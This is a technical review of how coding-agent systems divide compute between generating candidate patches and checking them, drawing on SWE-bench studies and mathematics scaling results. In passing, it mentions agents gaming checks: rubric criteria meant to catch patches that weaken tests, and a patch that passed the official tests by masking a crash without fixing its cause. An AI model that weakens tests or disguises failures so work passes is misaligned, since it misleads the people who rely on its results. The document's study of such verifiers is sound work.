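Scoring patches one at a time works only if the judge applies the same standard to each. Comparing two patches doesn't require a fixed standard, and it draws the judge's attention to where they differ. *V₁* (2026) tests both methods on SWE-bench Lite, with eight patches per issue from Gemini 2.5 Flash and a judge that sees only the issue and the patches. Choosing the first patch solved 26.3% of the issues, choosing by individual scores solved 28.3%, and choosing by pairwise comparison solved 33.3%.

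Some of that advantage may come from a larger checking budget. When Kwok and colleagues ran both methods on SWE-bench Lite, the pairwise method had three times the budget of separate marking but scored only 1.3 points higher (31.0% against 29.7%). Their own method, which also compares pairs but uses the probabilities, reached 33.0% with twice the budget of separate marking.

Models that compare patches have their own biases, such as preferring the first patch or the longer one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prompt the model to ignore visible effort and prefer the patch that fixes the issue with the fewest changes. Before choosing, the model must diagnose the problem in one sentence, using only the issue text, and list what each patch changes. This should make a confidently written but misguided patch less likely to influence the diagnosis.

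The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 28 with eight candidates to 190 with twenty. Kwok and colleagues reduce it with a tournament:

1. The system arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each one with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out a preference for either position on average.
2. It takes the k candidates with the best results and compares them with each other and with all the rest.
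3. It submits the candidate with the highest average result over all its comparisons.

With N candidates and k leaders, this takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 74 for twenty candidates and three leaders.

In a test on Terminal-Bench V2 with twenty trajectories per task, a random trajectory succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs raised this to 67.4% but took 13,111 comparisons. The tournament with three leaders reached 66.2% with 4,723 comparisons, and *V₁*'s method reached 64.6% with 1,400. *V₁*'s method therefore achieved about four fifths of the improvement with about a tenth of the comparisons, and a system with a fixed budget could use most of the compute this saves for something else.

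### Criteria written for each issue

A judge that sees only the issue and the patch has to work out what a good fix would look like every time. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, do this once per issue. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a list of criteria, called a rubric, with a weight from 1 to 3 for each. The criteria cover four areas:

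- whether the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient
- whether the patch does what the issue asks
- whether it avoids cheating, such as weakening tests, and needless changes
- whether the code should behave correctly when it runs.

GPT-5 then reads each patch and decides which criteria it meets. The patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

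Exploring the repository makes the criteria more specific. For one issue, the criteria written from the issue text alone required a patch that "targets code paths handling relational operators". After looking at the code, the agent named the method to add and the class it belonged in. When the agent had no access to the repository, the solve rate after selection was 4.0 points lower for one set of candidates and 1.4 points lower for the other.

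Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubrics with other verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, using 16 candidates per issue from each of two models. Sonnet also wrote the tests and the reference patches, and GPT-5 did all the judging. They showed the judge only the final patches, not the trajectories, so that the agents' explanations wouldn't sway it.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
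|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other candidates | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a reference patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Patch classifier (GPT-5 scores each patch directly) | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selection (coverage) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics recovered 63% and 56% of the gap between random choice and perfect selection, compared with 38% and 36% for generated tests. Rubrics cost $0.29 per issue and generated tests cost $0.52. But the test method left out the existing regression tests, which had helped so much in R2E-Gym, so the result doesn't show that rubrics beat a full set of tests. Combining rubrics with the generated tests worked better than either alone.

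Much of the benefit comes from the strength of the model that writes the rubrics. On the Qwen3-Coder candidates, rubrics by the best models led to a solve rate of about 54%. Rubrics by Qwen3-Coder led to only about 45%, which is less than GPT-5 achieved by scoring the patches directly. A user with access to Sonnet could also have it write the patch, so the experiment is better evidence of how to use a strong judge than of whether to pay for one.

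Rubrics fail mostly by being too prescriptive. A criterion may require a change in a particular function when a fix elsewhere would work just as well. The human fixes scored only 0.82 on average under Sonnet's rubrics, and some lost points for the location of their edits.

However, some patches that pass the official tests deserve their low scores. In one Matplotlib issue, saving a figure crashed because the program passed an empty value where it needed a renderer, the component that draws the figure. One candidate patch passed the official tests but got a low score because it prevented the crash by returning a box of size zero whenever the renderer was missing. On a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5 classed 54% of the objections to such patches as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause, and 46% as redundant, too strict or otherwise mistaken. GPT-5 had also graded the patches,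 so it was partly reviewing its own work.

### Agreement among candidates

In the table above, choosing the patch most similar to the others did almost as well as running generated tests, even though it uses no judge. This works because correct patches for an issue tend to resemble each other, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many different ways. It fails when several patches contain the same mistake, which is common when they all come from one agent.

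PatchFusion, a system by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, uses agreement to choose a patch and then to improve it. It reads only the code changes, runs no tests and calls no model. Its output is a single patch, which it produces by fixed rules:

1. It merges identical patches and counts the copies.
2. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names in their edits. For each pair, it measures the overlap as the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either patch. It then picks the group with the best overall support.
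3. Within that group, it chooses a representative patch, favouring patches with many copies and a strong resemblance to the others.
4. It splits the patches into small edits, each consisting of a stretch of original code and its replacement. It keeps edits that recur in several patches, drops unsupported ones from the representative, and can add recurring edits to other functions.

Yang and colleagues tested it on patches that six different systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified.

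| Method | Issues solved (of 500) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a combined patch | 317 |
| Most common identical patch | 384 |
| Random choice | 388 |
| Most common patch among those passing regression tests | 392 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro chooses a patch | 396 |
| Best single system | 396 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 403 |
| PatchFusion without step 4 | 421 |
| PatchFusion | 426 |
| Perfect selection (coverage) | 443 |

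PatchFusion recovered 69% of the gap between random choice and perfect selection, and took about three milliseconds per issue to decide. Most of the gain came from choosing a better patch, and merging patches solved the last five issues. Results were much worse when a model wrote the combined patch. For 96 issues, DeepSeek's patch couldn't be applied to the code, and the model often replaced a correct candidate with a new patch that failed.

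PatchFusion solved 41 issues that the best single system missed, and missed 11 that that system solved. At least 36 of the 41 had a correct patch from one of the other systems, although the paper's abstract describes the 41 as bugs "that no single source solves". An issue with no correct candidate can only be solved by a new patch, and step 4, which builds new patches, accounts for five of the issues solved.

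One of those five shows how merging can overcome the coverage limit. When Django opened a database shell, it could start the shell with an empty set of environment variables instead of passing on the user's. The fix required one change in the PostgreSQL code and another in the shared code that starts the shell. All six candidates were wrong. Some made only the first change and others only the second, with each change appearing in three candidates. PatchFusion combined the two changes and solved the issue.

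Coverage counts only complete candidate patches, so a selector that must submit one of them unchanged would have failed on this issue however good its judgment was. Merging creates a new candidate, so it is a form of generation that takes very little compute. It can exceed coverage only if it solves more issues that had no correct candidate than it loses by overlooking correct ones. PatchFusion's total of 426 is still below the coverage of 443.

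Merging also needs useful pieces, and different systems supply more of them. With candidates from several systems, PatchFusion solved 92–95% of the SWE-bench Verified issues that had a correct candidate, regardless of the number of systems. On Defects4J, a benchmark of Java bugs, all the candidates came from one model, and the share fell from 68% with two candidates to 58% with ten. More attempts by the same model produced new correct patches faster than agreement could identify them.

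Most of the remaining errors came from choosing between close variants. Before merging, PatchFusion had chosen a wrong patch for 55 issues that had a correct candidate, across SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual benchmark. For 42 of them, the correct patch was in the same group as the chosen one. In many of these cases, the wrong patch did better on every measure of agreement, so to choose correctly, a system would need some evidence about what the code does.

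## What does checking cost, and where can it be saved?

A check can use less of one resource than another attempt would, but more of a different one. Two systems with an "equal budget" may use the same number of tokens but differ in dollar cost, agent steps, machine time or waiting time.

### Units of budget

Most of the tokens a coding agent uses are its own history. At each turn, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, so the output of a command at turn 5 of a 50-turn attempt goes to the model 45 times. Model providers can cache their work on this repeated text and charge much less for reading it again.

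*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes separate prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5's new input, cache writes, cache reads, and output. Output costs the most per token and cache reads the least. But the agent reads so much cached text that cache reads made up the largest share of both tokens and cost in every phase of an attempt.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, combine the main prices in one formula, with a new input token as the unit:

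cost = new input + c × cached input + p × output.

They set p at 4 and try two values of c, 0.1 for a large cache discount and 1 for none.

In a hypothetical example, a user has eight candidate patches and can pay either for a ninth attempt or for a judge model to read the eight existing trajectories. The attempt takes 50 turns, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 300 of them output. The judge reads 50,000 tokens per trajectory and writes 500. Prices per million tokens are $3 for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output.

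| Unit | One more attempt | Judging eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 1,290,000 | 404,000 |
| Output tokens | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost with the cache discount | $0.74 | $1.26 |
| Cost without the discount | $4.05 | $1.26 |
| Agent steps | 50 | 0 |
| Model calls that must run in sequence | 50 | 1 |

A round of judging uses less than a third as many tokens as an extra attempt but costs 70% more, because the judge's first reading of every trajectory is billed at full price. An extra attempt therefore uses as many tokens as three rounds of judging, yet the money spent on one round would pay for almost two attempts.

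Token counts can also rise while the bill falls. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the raw record of a similar past repair. With GPT-5-mini, the agent used 16% more input tokens and 17% more output tokens, but the bill fell by 1.1%, presumably because more of the input came from the cache.

Running tests takes machine time that hardly shows up in a token budget. The selector in Kozuchi Agent makes no model calls, but Bahrami and colleagues ran test suites 21,635 times to choose patches for 495 issues, or about 44 times per issue. Running all eight suites on all eight patches for every issue would have taken 31,680 runs. They avoided about a third of these by testing identical patches only once and leaving out unusable suites. They also suggest skipping the tests when all the patches are identical, but they haven't tried it.

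Waiting time depends on what can run in parallel. The median Kozuchi attempt took 46 minutes, and the slowest 5% took nearly two hours or more. With enough machines, a user who runs eight attempts at once waits only for the slowest. Selection adds to this wait because it can't finish until the last candidate is ready.

Even the number of candidates is an imprecise measure of budget. In the runs Bai and colleagues studied, the most expensive of four attempts at the same issue cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. Agents also predicted their own token use poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate its use.

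### Filtering candidates before a verifier reads them

The trained scorer in a hybrid verifier like R2E-Gym's must read every trajectory. *LatentSift* reports token use for DeepSWE-Preview with 16 candidates per issue. Generating the candidates takes about 850,000 tokens, and checking them takes about 1,050,000 (1,035,000 in the detailed results). The scorer uses about 827,000 of the checking tokens, and writing tests uses the rest.

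These figures make checking look more expensive relative to generation than it would on most bills. The generation total is 53,000 tokens per candidate, about the length of one trajectory, so it apparently excludes the history that the harness resends at each turn. The median Kozuchi attempt's 6.2 million input tokens include that history.

*LatentSift* replaces the scorer's first reading with information that the agent's model has already computed. A language model represents each token it processes as long lists of numbers called hidden states. At every step of an attempt, the filter averages the final layer's hidden states separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

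The filter then compares these averages with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful training trajectories, all from repositories outside the benchmark. For each one, it finds the nearest state of each type and calculates

margin = distance to the nearest unsuccessful state − distance to the nearest successful state.

A positive margin means the step looks more like past successes than past failures. The filter averages the margins over the attempt, with weights that grow at each step, since later steps reflect more feedback. It ranks the issue's candidates on each kind of text, scales the ranks from 0 to 1, and keeps each candidate's lowest of the three. A candidate with ranks of 0.67, 1.00 and 0.33 gets 0.33. To get the final score, the filter averages this number with a rank from a small linear model trained on the same trajectories.

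The better half of the candidates go on to the regression and generated tests. The original scorer then evaluates only the candidates that remain, about four of the sixteen for DeepSWE-Preview and the larger R2E-Gym agent.

| Agent | Checking tokens per issue, before | After | Saving | Best@16 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1,035,000 | 392,000 | 62.1% | 59.26% | 60.06% |
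| R2E-Gym, 32B | 600,000 | 305,000 | 49.1% | 46.56% | 47.73% |
| CWM, 32B | 930,000 | 467,000 | 49.8% | 54.21% | 54.21% |
| R2E-Gym, 14B | 575,000 | 291,000 | 49.4% | 43.28% | 42.95% |

The solve rates changed by between −0.33 and +1.17 points, or at most about six issues, so the filter saves tokens without much effect on accuracy. For DeepSWE-Preview, it saves about 34% of all tokens, including those used for generation. More than half of the remaining checking tokens are used to write tests, and the filter doesn't reduce that number.

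Discarding half of the candidates while keeping a correct patch is also fairly easy, because an issue with one correct patch often has several. For DeepSWE-Preview, a random half still contained a correct patch on 93.2% of the issues that had one. Choosing the half with the scorer raised this to 97.4%, and *LatentSift* raised it to 97.7%.

A much simpler filter, keeping the attempts with the fewest steps, worked almost as well for the 32-billion-parameter R2E-Gym agent, with a solve rate of 47.60%. For DeepSWE-Preview it reached only 58.39%, below the original workflow. This filter could still be worth trying with a closed model, because users can't see the model's hidden states. The R2E-Gym agent did better with the scorer made for DeepSWE, solving 49.70% in the full workflow, but this used about twice as many checking tokens as the filtered version.

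The filter that its designers call "token-free" still has to store hidden states, search the training examples for the nearest ones and run the linear model. Token counts don't include this computation.

### Checking at the end, at every step or only when in doubt

A system that chooses among finished attempts has to pay for all of them. It could instead check the agent's actions during a single attempt and steer it away from mistakes. *SWE-VERIFIER* compares the costs of the two approaches. If the input for an ordinary attempt costs x and the output costs y, then choosing among n finished attempts costs about

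n(x + y) + the cost of the judge.

For checks during an attempt, suppose that at a share c of the steps the agent proposes n actions instead of one, and a verifier picks which to carry out. The total is then about

(1 − z) × {x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + the cost of deciding when to check.

Here z is the proportion by which better choices shorten the attempt, α is the price of cached input relative to new input, and β is the cost of the verifier's output relative to the agent's. The first two terms in the braces cover the agent's input and output, including the extra proposals, and the third covers the verifier's.

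Suppose input makes up 80% of the baseline cost, α is 0.2, β is 2, and there are three proposals per check. An attempt with every step checked then costs 2.92 times the baseline if it is no shorter. Checking would have to shorten the attempt by 66% to break even, but the largest reductions in the experiments were 17% and 19%. With only 5% of the steps checked, the attempt costs 1.10 times the baseline and breaks even with a 9% reduction.

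*SWE-VERIFIER* uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide when to check and to choose an action. The model gives each action the agent proposes a score from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, such as 0.2, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the agent proposes more actions and carries out the one with the highest score. In the most accurate version, the model first writes criteria for judging an action and then scores the action against them.

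The training examples came from successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, weaker and stronger models proposed alternative actions. The researchers ran these actions, and GPT-5.6 scored each one using its immediate result. The small model learned to predict the results and scores from the action and the history alone.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved by agents built on two open-weight models. Costs are relative to a single unchecked attempt by the same agent.

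| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Choosing among three finished attempts | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Every step, checked by the agent's own model | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, checked by an untrained small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
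| Doubtful steps only, trained small model | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Perfect selection among three attempts | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

The selective method checked fewer than 4% of the steps and matched or beat every other practical method at a fraction of the cost. Here too, the comparison depends on the unit of measurement. When MiniMax-M2.7 checked its own work at every step, its attempts were 17% shorter than without checking and used the fewest agent steps of any method in the table, but they cost more than three times as much as attempts without checking.

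The gains in solve rate are less certain than the savings. With each model, selective checking solved eight or nine more issues than no checking. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors for MiniMax-M2.7 and 2.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither gain is conclusive with so few runs, though their agreement strengthens the evidence. The DeepSeek result is the cleaner test because the researchers chose the thresholds for MiniMax-M2.7 on 202 of the same 500 issues. For DeepSeek, they used a single threshold without further tuning, and none of the training actions came from that model.

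The cost figures also leave out the small model, which has to read the history and score every proposed action, not just the doubtful ones. If it read as much as the agent does and cost a tenth as much per token, its input alone would add about 8% to the baseline cost. That would nearly double the 9% overhead for MiniMax-M2.7, but the agent's total cost would still be about a third of the cost of choosing among three finished attempts.

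Choosing among finished attempts did badly mainly because the judge was weak. The judge was each agent's own model, which compared the attempts using the LLM-as-a-Verifier method. MiniMax-M2.7 recovered only about 6% of the gap between no checking and perfect selection, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash recovered about 21%. With a better judge, choosing among the same three attempts could solve more issues than selective checking did, though the attempts alone would cost three times the baseline.

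More frequent checking sometimes made results worse. On the 202-issue subset, a version of the small model trained to give scores without criteria raised MiniMax-M2.7's solve rate from 68.5% to 72.3% when it checked fewer than 1% of the steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it checked every step. The researchers suggest this is because the small model was trained on examples with very different actions, whereas one agent's proposals for a step may differ only slightly. The model may therefore be better at spotting a doubtful action than at choosing between similar ones.

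Early trials suggest that the timing of checks also matters. With checks on only the final steps before submission, about 4% of all steps, the agent solved 76.6% of issues at 1.29 times the baseline cost. With checks on every fifth step, it solved 75.0% at 1.39 times the baseline cost. These were single runs, so the difference might be chance. Telling the agent about the verifier and asking it for varied proposals lowered the solve rate to about 70%, apparently because producing alternatives disrupted its exploration of the code.

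### Stopping when a patch looks good enough

An agent can save compute by generating fewer candidates. EET, a system built by Guo and colleagues, uses records of past repairs to decide when to stop. After an agent has attempted a set of earlier issues, a language model summarises each successful attempt, recording the problem, the main steps, and how confident one should be in the fix and why. For a new issue, EET retrieves the most similar summary, if it is similar enough, and gives it to the agent.

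It can then save compute in two places. During an attempt, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each code edit or test run and stops if the rating is above 90. After each finished patch, the model rates the patch in the same way:

- Above 90, the system generates no more candidates because the patch is probably right.
- Below 40, it also stops, because the issue is probably too hard for this agent.
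- In between, it generates another candidate, up to the usual limit.

The normal selector then chooses among whatever patches exist.

Guo and colleagues tested EET on SWE-bench Verified with three agents and two models. Costs fell by 19% to 55%, and the solve rate never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. Trae Agent, which normally generates three patches per issue, is the most relevant because it uses both kinds of stopping. With GPT-5-mini, the cost of running the benchmark fell from $161.79 to $116.18 and the solve rate stayed at 66.2%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the cost fell from $170.01 to $107.56 and the solve rate from 70.2% to 70.0%.

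With early stopping, Trae Agent generated an average of 2.1 to 2.5 patches per issue. EET reportedly stopped early on 10–12% of issues for this agent, but even if it had stopped after the first patch each time, the average would still be above 2.7. The reported share must therefore leave out some of the stops.

Deciding after each candidate whether to stop also lengthens the wait, because the attempts have to run one after another. If each attempt takes 20 minutes, three in parallel take about 20 minutes, but a sequence averaging 2.1 attempts takes an average of 42 minutes.

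Giving up on hard issues saved more than accepting good patches early. In a trial on 100 other issues, using only the lower threshold, set at 40, cut Trae Agent's cost by 19%, while using only the upper threshold, set at 90, cut it by 10%. Neither changed the solve rate of 28%. However, the solve rate was sensitive to these settings. Lowering the upper threshold to 85 reduced it to 25%, and raising the lower one to 50 reduced it to 24%.

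The ratings were better calibrated for some agents than for others. Of Trae Agent's patches rated above 90, 88.7% were correct with GPT-5-mini and 92.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2. For Agentless with GPT-5-mini, only 63.6% of the patches rated above 90 were correct. Of the patches rated below 40, 9–14% were correct.

Stopping at a wrong patch does harm only if the system would otherwise have submitted a correct one. Suppose 11% of the patches above the threshold are wrong, and further attempts would have led to a correct submission in a quarter of those cases. Early stopping then loses about 3% of the issues on which it stops. It may offset some of this loss, because a selector with only one candidate can't replace a correct patch with a wrong one.

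The agent needed the past repairs to decide well when to stop. When Guo and colleagues removed them from Trae Agent but kept the stopping rules, the cost was 58.9% lower than the original agent's, but the solve rate was also 10.4 points lower. With the past repairs and no early stopping, the agent cost 3.1% more than the original and its solve rate was 0.4 points higher.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also finds that agents are too confident. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 22–35% of their coding tasks, and all three overestimated their chances of success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibration before it can be used as a probability.

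### Stopping after the tests pass

An agent's own tests offer a more concrete signal than its stated confidence. Yang and colleagues replayed about 6,000 attempts by open models and ran the hidden tests on the intermediate patches to see what stopping earlier would have changed. In a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after its own tests first passed. These extra commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those attempts, but in at least 80% of the attempts the agent submitted the patch it already had when those tests first passed.

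The main rule the researchers tested stops an attempt once the same patch has passed the agent's tests twice. On 386 new attempts, it cut the cost by 22.8% and lowered the solve rate by 1.0 point. The experiment was too small to rule out a loss of more than two points, the limit they had set in advance. Passing the agent's own tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct, since about 30% of the attempts that passed them failed the hidden tests.

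The effect on the solve rate is the product of three factors:

change in solve rate = −r × u × δ,

where r is the share of attempts that the rule stops and u is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch. The last factor, δ, is the net benefit of those changes: the share that would have fixed a wrong patch minus the share that would have broken a correct one. A user can measure r and u from ordinary attempts, but needs the hidden tests, or some other reliable check, to measure δ.

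For Qwen3.6-27B, δ was similar in mini-SWE-agent (0.07) and SWE-agent (0.08), but u was 10% in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in SWE-agent. As a result, applying the same rule to all the recorded attempts lowered the solve rate by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 points in SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they fixed, so stopping early raised the solve rate by 0.9 points.

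Asking the agent whether it had finished didn't work. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B agreed to submit in only 6–7% of cases, even though its patch was already correct in most of the cases where it continued. The same model can evidently be too cautious about stopping and still submit many wrong patches.

With perfect hindsight, a system could have saved about 75% of the cost of these attempts in mini-SWE-agent. Nearly half of that saving would have come from abandoning the 30% of attempts that never produced a correct patch. Acting on predictions of failure is risky, however. *StopLoss* (2026) warns that early stopping can lower an agent's success rate unnoticed, so it reports both the savings and the successful attempts its system wrongly ended. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) points out that even accurate predictions may not improve results, because intervening can rescue failing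 attempts but also disrupt ones that would have succeeded.

The effect of stopping attempts early depends largely on what the system does next. Suppose 70 of 100 attempts would succeed, and a predictor stops 24 of the 30 that would fail along with 7 that would succeed. If the system gives up on all 31 issues, it solves 7 fewer. If it starts a new attempt on each, and these succeed on 10% of the 24 and 85% of the 7, it gains about 2.4 issues and loses about 1, for a net gain of about 1.4. However, the new attempts use some or all of the compute that stopping saved.

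## How should a fixed budget be divided between candidates and checks?

Let B be the budget for one issue, c the cost of generating a candidate, v the cost of a check, and k the number of checks on each candidate. Every candidate then costs c + kv in total, so the system can afford

N = B / (c + kv)

candidates, rounded down. B, c and v must be in the same unit.

Suppose the system has N candidates with k checks each and solves a share S(N, k) of issues. It can add a candidate, which costs c + kv because the new candidate needs checking too. Or it can add a check to every existing candidate, which costs Nv. Extra compute should go to whichever use adds more expected solved issues per unit of cost, so the system should compare

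[S(N + 1, k) − S(N, k)] / (c + kv) with [S(N, k + 1) − S(N, k)] / (Nv).

On a single issue, each extra candidate adds less to the chance of success than the one before. If the system submits the first patch that the verifier accepts, the Nth candidate matters only when the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones. It therefore adds a(1 − s)^(N−1) to the chance of success, where, as before, a is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, whether or not it is correct.

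This marginal rule can mislead because it accounts for only the next step. In a majority vote, a second verdict on each patch may change nothing even though a third would help, and a system that considers only the benefit of the second would never request the third. When there are only a few options, calculating S for each complete plan is safer.

### A light check or a thorough one?

In this invented example, each candidate takes 1 unit of compute to generate and has a 40% chance of being correct. The two verifiers compared earlier both accept 80% of correct patches. The light one takes 0.25 units per check and accepts 30% of wrong patches, while the thorough one takes 1.5 units and accepts 15%. As before, the system picks at random among accepted patches.

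| Budget | Candidates with light check | Success | Candidates with thorough check | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 48% | 1 | 32% |
| 5 | 4 | 60% | 2 | 51% |
| 7.5 | 6 | 63% | 3 | 62% |
| 10 | 8 | 64% | 4 | 69% |
| 20 | 16 | 64% | 8 | 77% |

At a budget of 5, the light check yields a correct patch 60% of the time, compared with 51% for the thorough check. Patches that pass the thorough check are more often correct (78% against 64%), but it has a 35% chance of rejecting both of its candidates. The light check has only a 6% chance of rejecting all four of its candidates.

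At a budget of 10, the thorough check has a higher success rate than the light check, 69% compared with 64%. The light check's four extra candidates help only in the 6% of cases where it rejected the first four, so they raise the success rate by less than four percentage points. With the thorough check, the larger budget cuts the chance of rejecting every candidate from 35% to 12% and raises the success rate by 18 percentage points.

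The marginal rule leads to the same choices. With two lightly checked candidates, another 2.5 units could be used to generate and lightly check two more, adding 12 points, or to upgrade both checks, adding 3. With four lightly checked candidates, another 5 units could be used to generate and lightly check four more, adding 4 points, or to upgrade all four checks, adding 9.

The budget at which the thorough check becomes worthwhile depends on how much compute the check uses. If it used 0.65 units instead of 1.5, a budget of 5 would cover three thoroughly checked candidates, and the thorough check would win at that budget too, by 62% to 60%.

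### Scaling rules from mathematics

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the best split on mathematics and science questions. The same language model, in some cases with extra training for checking, wrote the solutions and then checked them. Each check was a step-by-step written review ending in a yes or no. The system averaged the reviews of each solution into a score and submitted the solution with the highest score. With one solution as the unit of cost, the total was

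C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of reviews per solution and λ is the length of a review relative to a solution. This is the budget equation with c = 1, v = λ and k = V.

Singhi and colleagues first compared reviewing with majority voting, which uses the whole budget to generate solutions and submits the most common final answer. On 128 problems from MATH, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with 32 reviews per solution matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each review was about twice as long as a solution, so generating and reviewing one solution took about as much compute as generating 65. When they counted all the compute, reviewing needed eight times as much as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

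With other models and harder questions, reviewing also beat voting only at high budgets. On GPQA, reviewing with Llama-3.3-70B took 256 times as much compute as voting for a 2.5% improvement.

They tried up to 128 solutions and 128 reviews per solution, found the most successful combination at each budget, and fitted power laws to the results. The last two columns show what the fitted laws imply for a tenfold increase in budget.

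| Model | Best number of solutions | Best number of reviews per solution | Solutions multiply by | Reviews per solution multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C^0.57 | C^0.39 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | C^0.75 | C^0.32 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | C^0.69 | C^0.43 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

Singhi and colleagues conclude that the number of solutions and the number of reviews per solution should both grow with the budget, with the number of solutions growing 1.5 to 2 times as fast. This factor is the ratio of the two growth exponents, which is 2.3 for the Qwen model. The exponents alone don't determine how many solutions or reviews per solution to use at a particular budget.

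These exponents may not hold for software repair. One reason is that the ratio of compute per check to compute per candidate, λ, is often very different. A candidate is a long trajectory with dozens of model calls, while a judge may read the final patch in one call. With λ at 2, eight checks raise the compute per candidate from 1 unit to 17, but if a check uses a tenth as much compute as a candidate, they raise it only to 1.8. A system can then run nearly all the useful checks from the start instead of adding them gradually as the budget grows.

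Repeated reviews are useful largely because single reviews are noisy, and in most cases Singhi and colleagues needed at least 32 per solution for good results. Better checks reduce the number needed. In their experiments, a model trained to write reviews matched one without that training while using as little as a sixteenth of the compute. A repair system can also run tests, but repeating a test on the same patch normally gives the same result, so extra checking with tests requires new ones.

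Finally, majority voting is much easier in mathematics than in coding. A program can tell whether two final answers to a math problem are the same, but two correct patches may have little code in common.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) show in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* how much the best split depends on the compute each check takes. They used a 32-billion-parameter model to generate solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. One verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads a solution once and returns a score. Scoring 32 solutions this way took 2% as much compute as generating them, whereas having a generative verifier write one review of each took 155% as much.

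Choosing the solution that the low-compute scorer rated highest solved 60.8% of the problems, less than the 66.6% from majority voting. Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, then choosing the answer with the highest total, solved 68.8%. Methods that combine scoring and voting this way beat the generative verifier up to a budget of about 2.2 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. Based on the compute figures Montgomery and colleagues report, that is enough for about 34 solutions with the low-compute scorer, or eight with two written reviews each. At larger budgets, extra solutions added less and the generative verifier eventually did better, as the thorough check did in the invented example.

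### Planning from a labelled pilot

A user can also measure how their own agent and verifier behave and plan from that. SPLIT, the budget planner in Iyengar's paper, starts from a labelled pilot, a set of tasks with several attempts at each, the verifier's verdicts on them, and the truth about which were correct. It then works in three steps:

1. It estimates how much the solve rate varies between tasks, how often different models fail on the same ones, and how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates.
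2. For each plan on a list, it uses the budget equation to work out how many candidates the plan can afford. A plan specifies which models to use and how many verdicts to buy per candidate, or which score a candidate must reach.
3. It predicts each plan's success rate with the success formula, averaged over tasks, and picks the plan with the highest prediction.

Iyengar ran the planner on half of the tasks in each benchmark and tested its choice on the other half. Regret is how many percentage points the choice fell short of the best plan on the second half. The table shows the average regret when language-model judges did the checking and each verdict took as much compute as generating a candidate.

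| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Always one verdict per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine verdicts per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Rule based on Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 0.05 | 1.20 |

Rules that used few verdicts did well on MATH-500, where the judges mostly made the same mistakes, but they did not do well on GPQA. No fixed rule on the number of verdicts suits both benchmarks, so a planner has to measure how correlated the judges' errors are.

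The rule based on Singhi and colleagues' exponents did far worse in a simulation on MATH, with a regret of about 12 points. This is weak evidence against the exponents, because Iyengar had paired them with the model that was most accurate in the pilot. The smallest budgets were too small for even one answer from that model, so the rule submitted nothing. At a budget of 4, SPLIT generated three answers with a smaller model and solved 36% of the problems.

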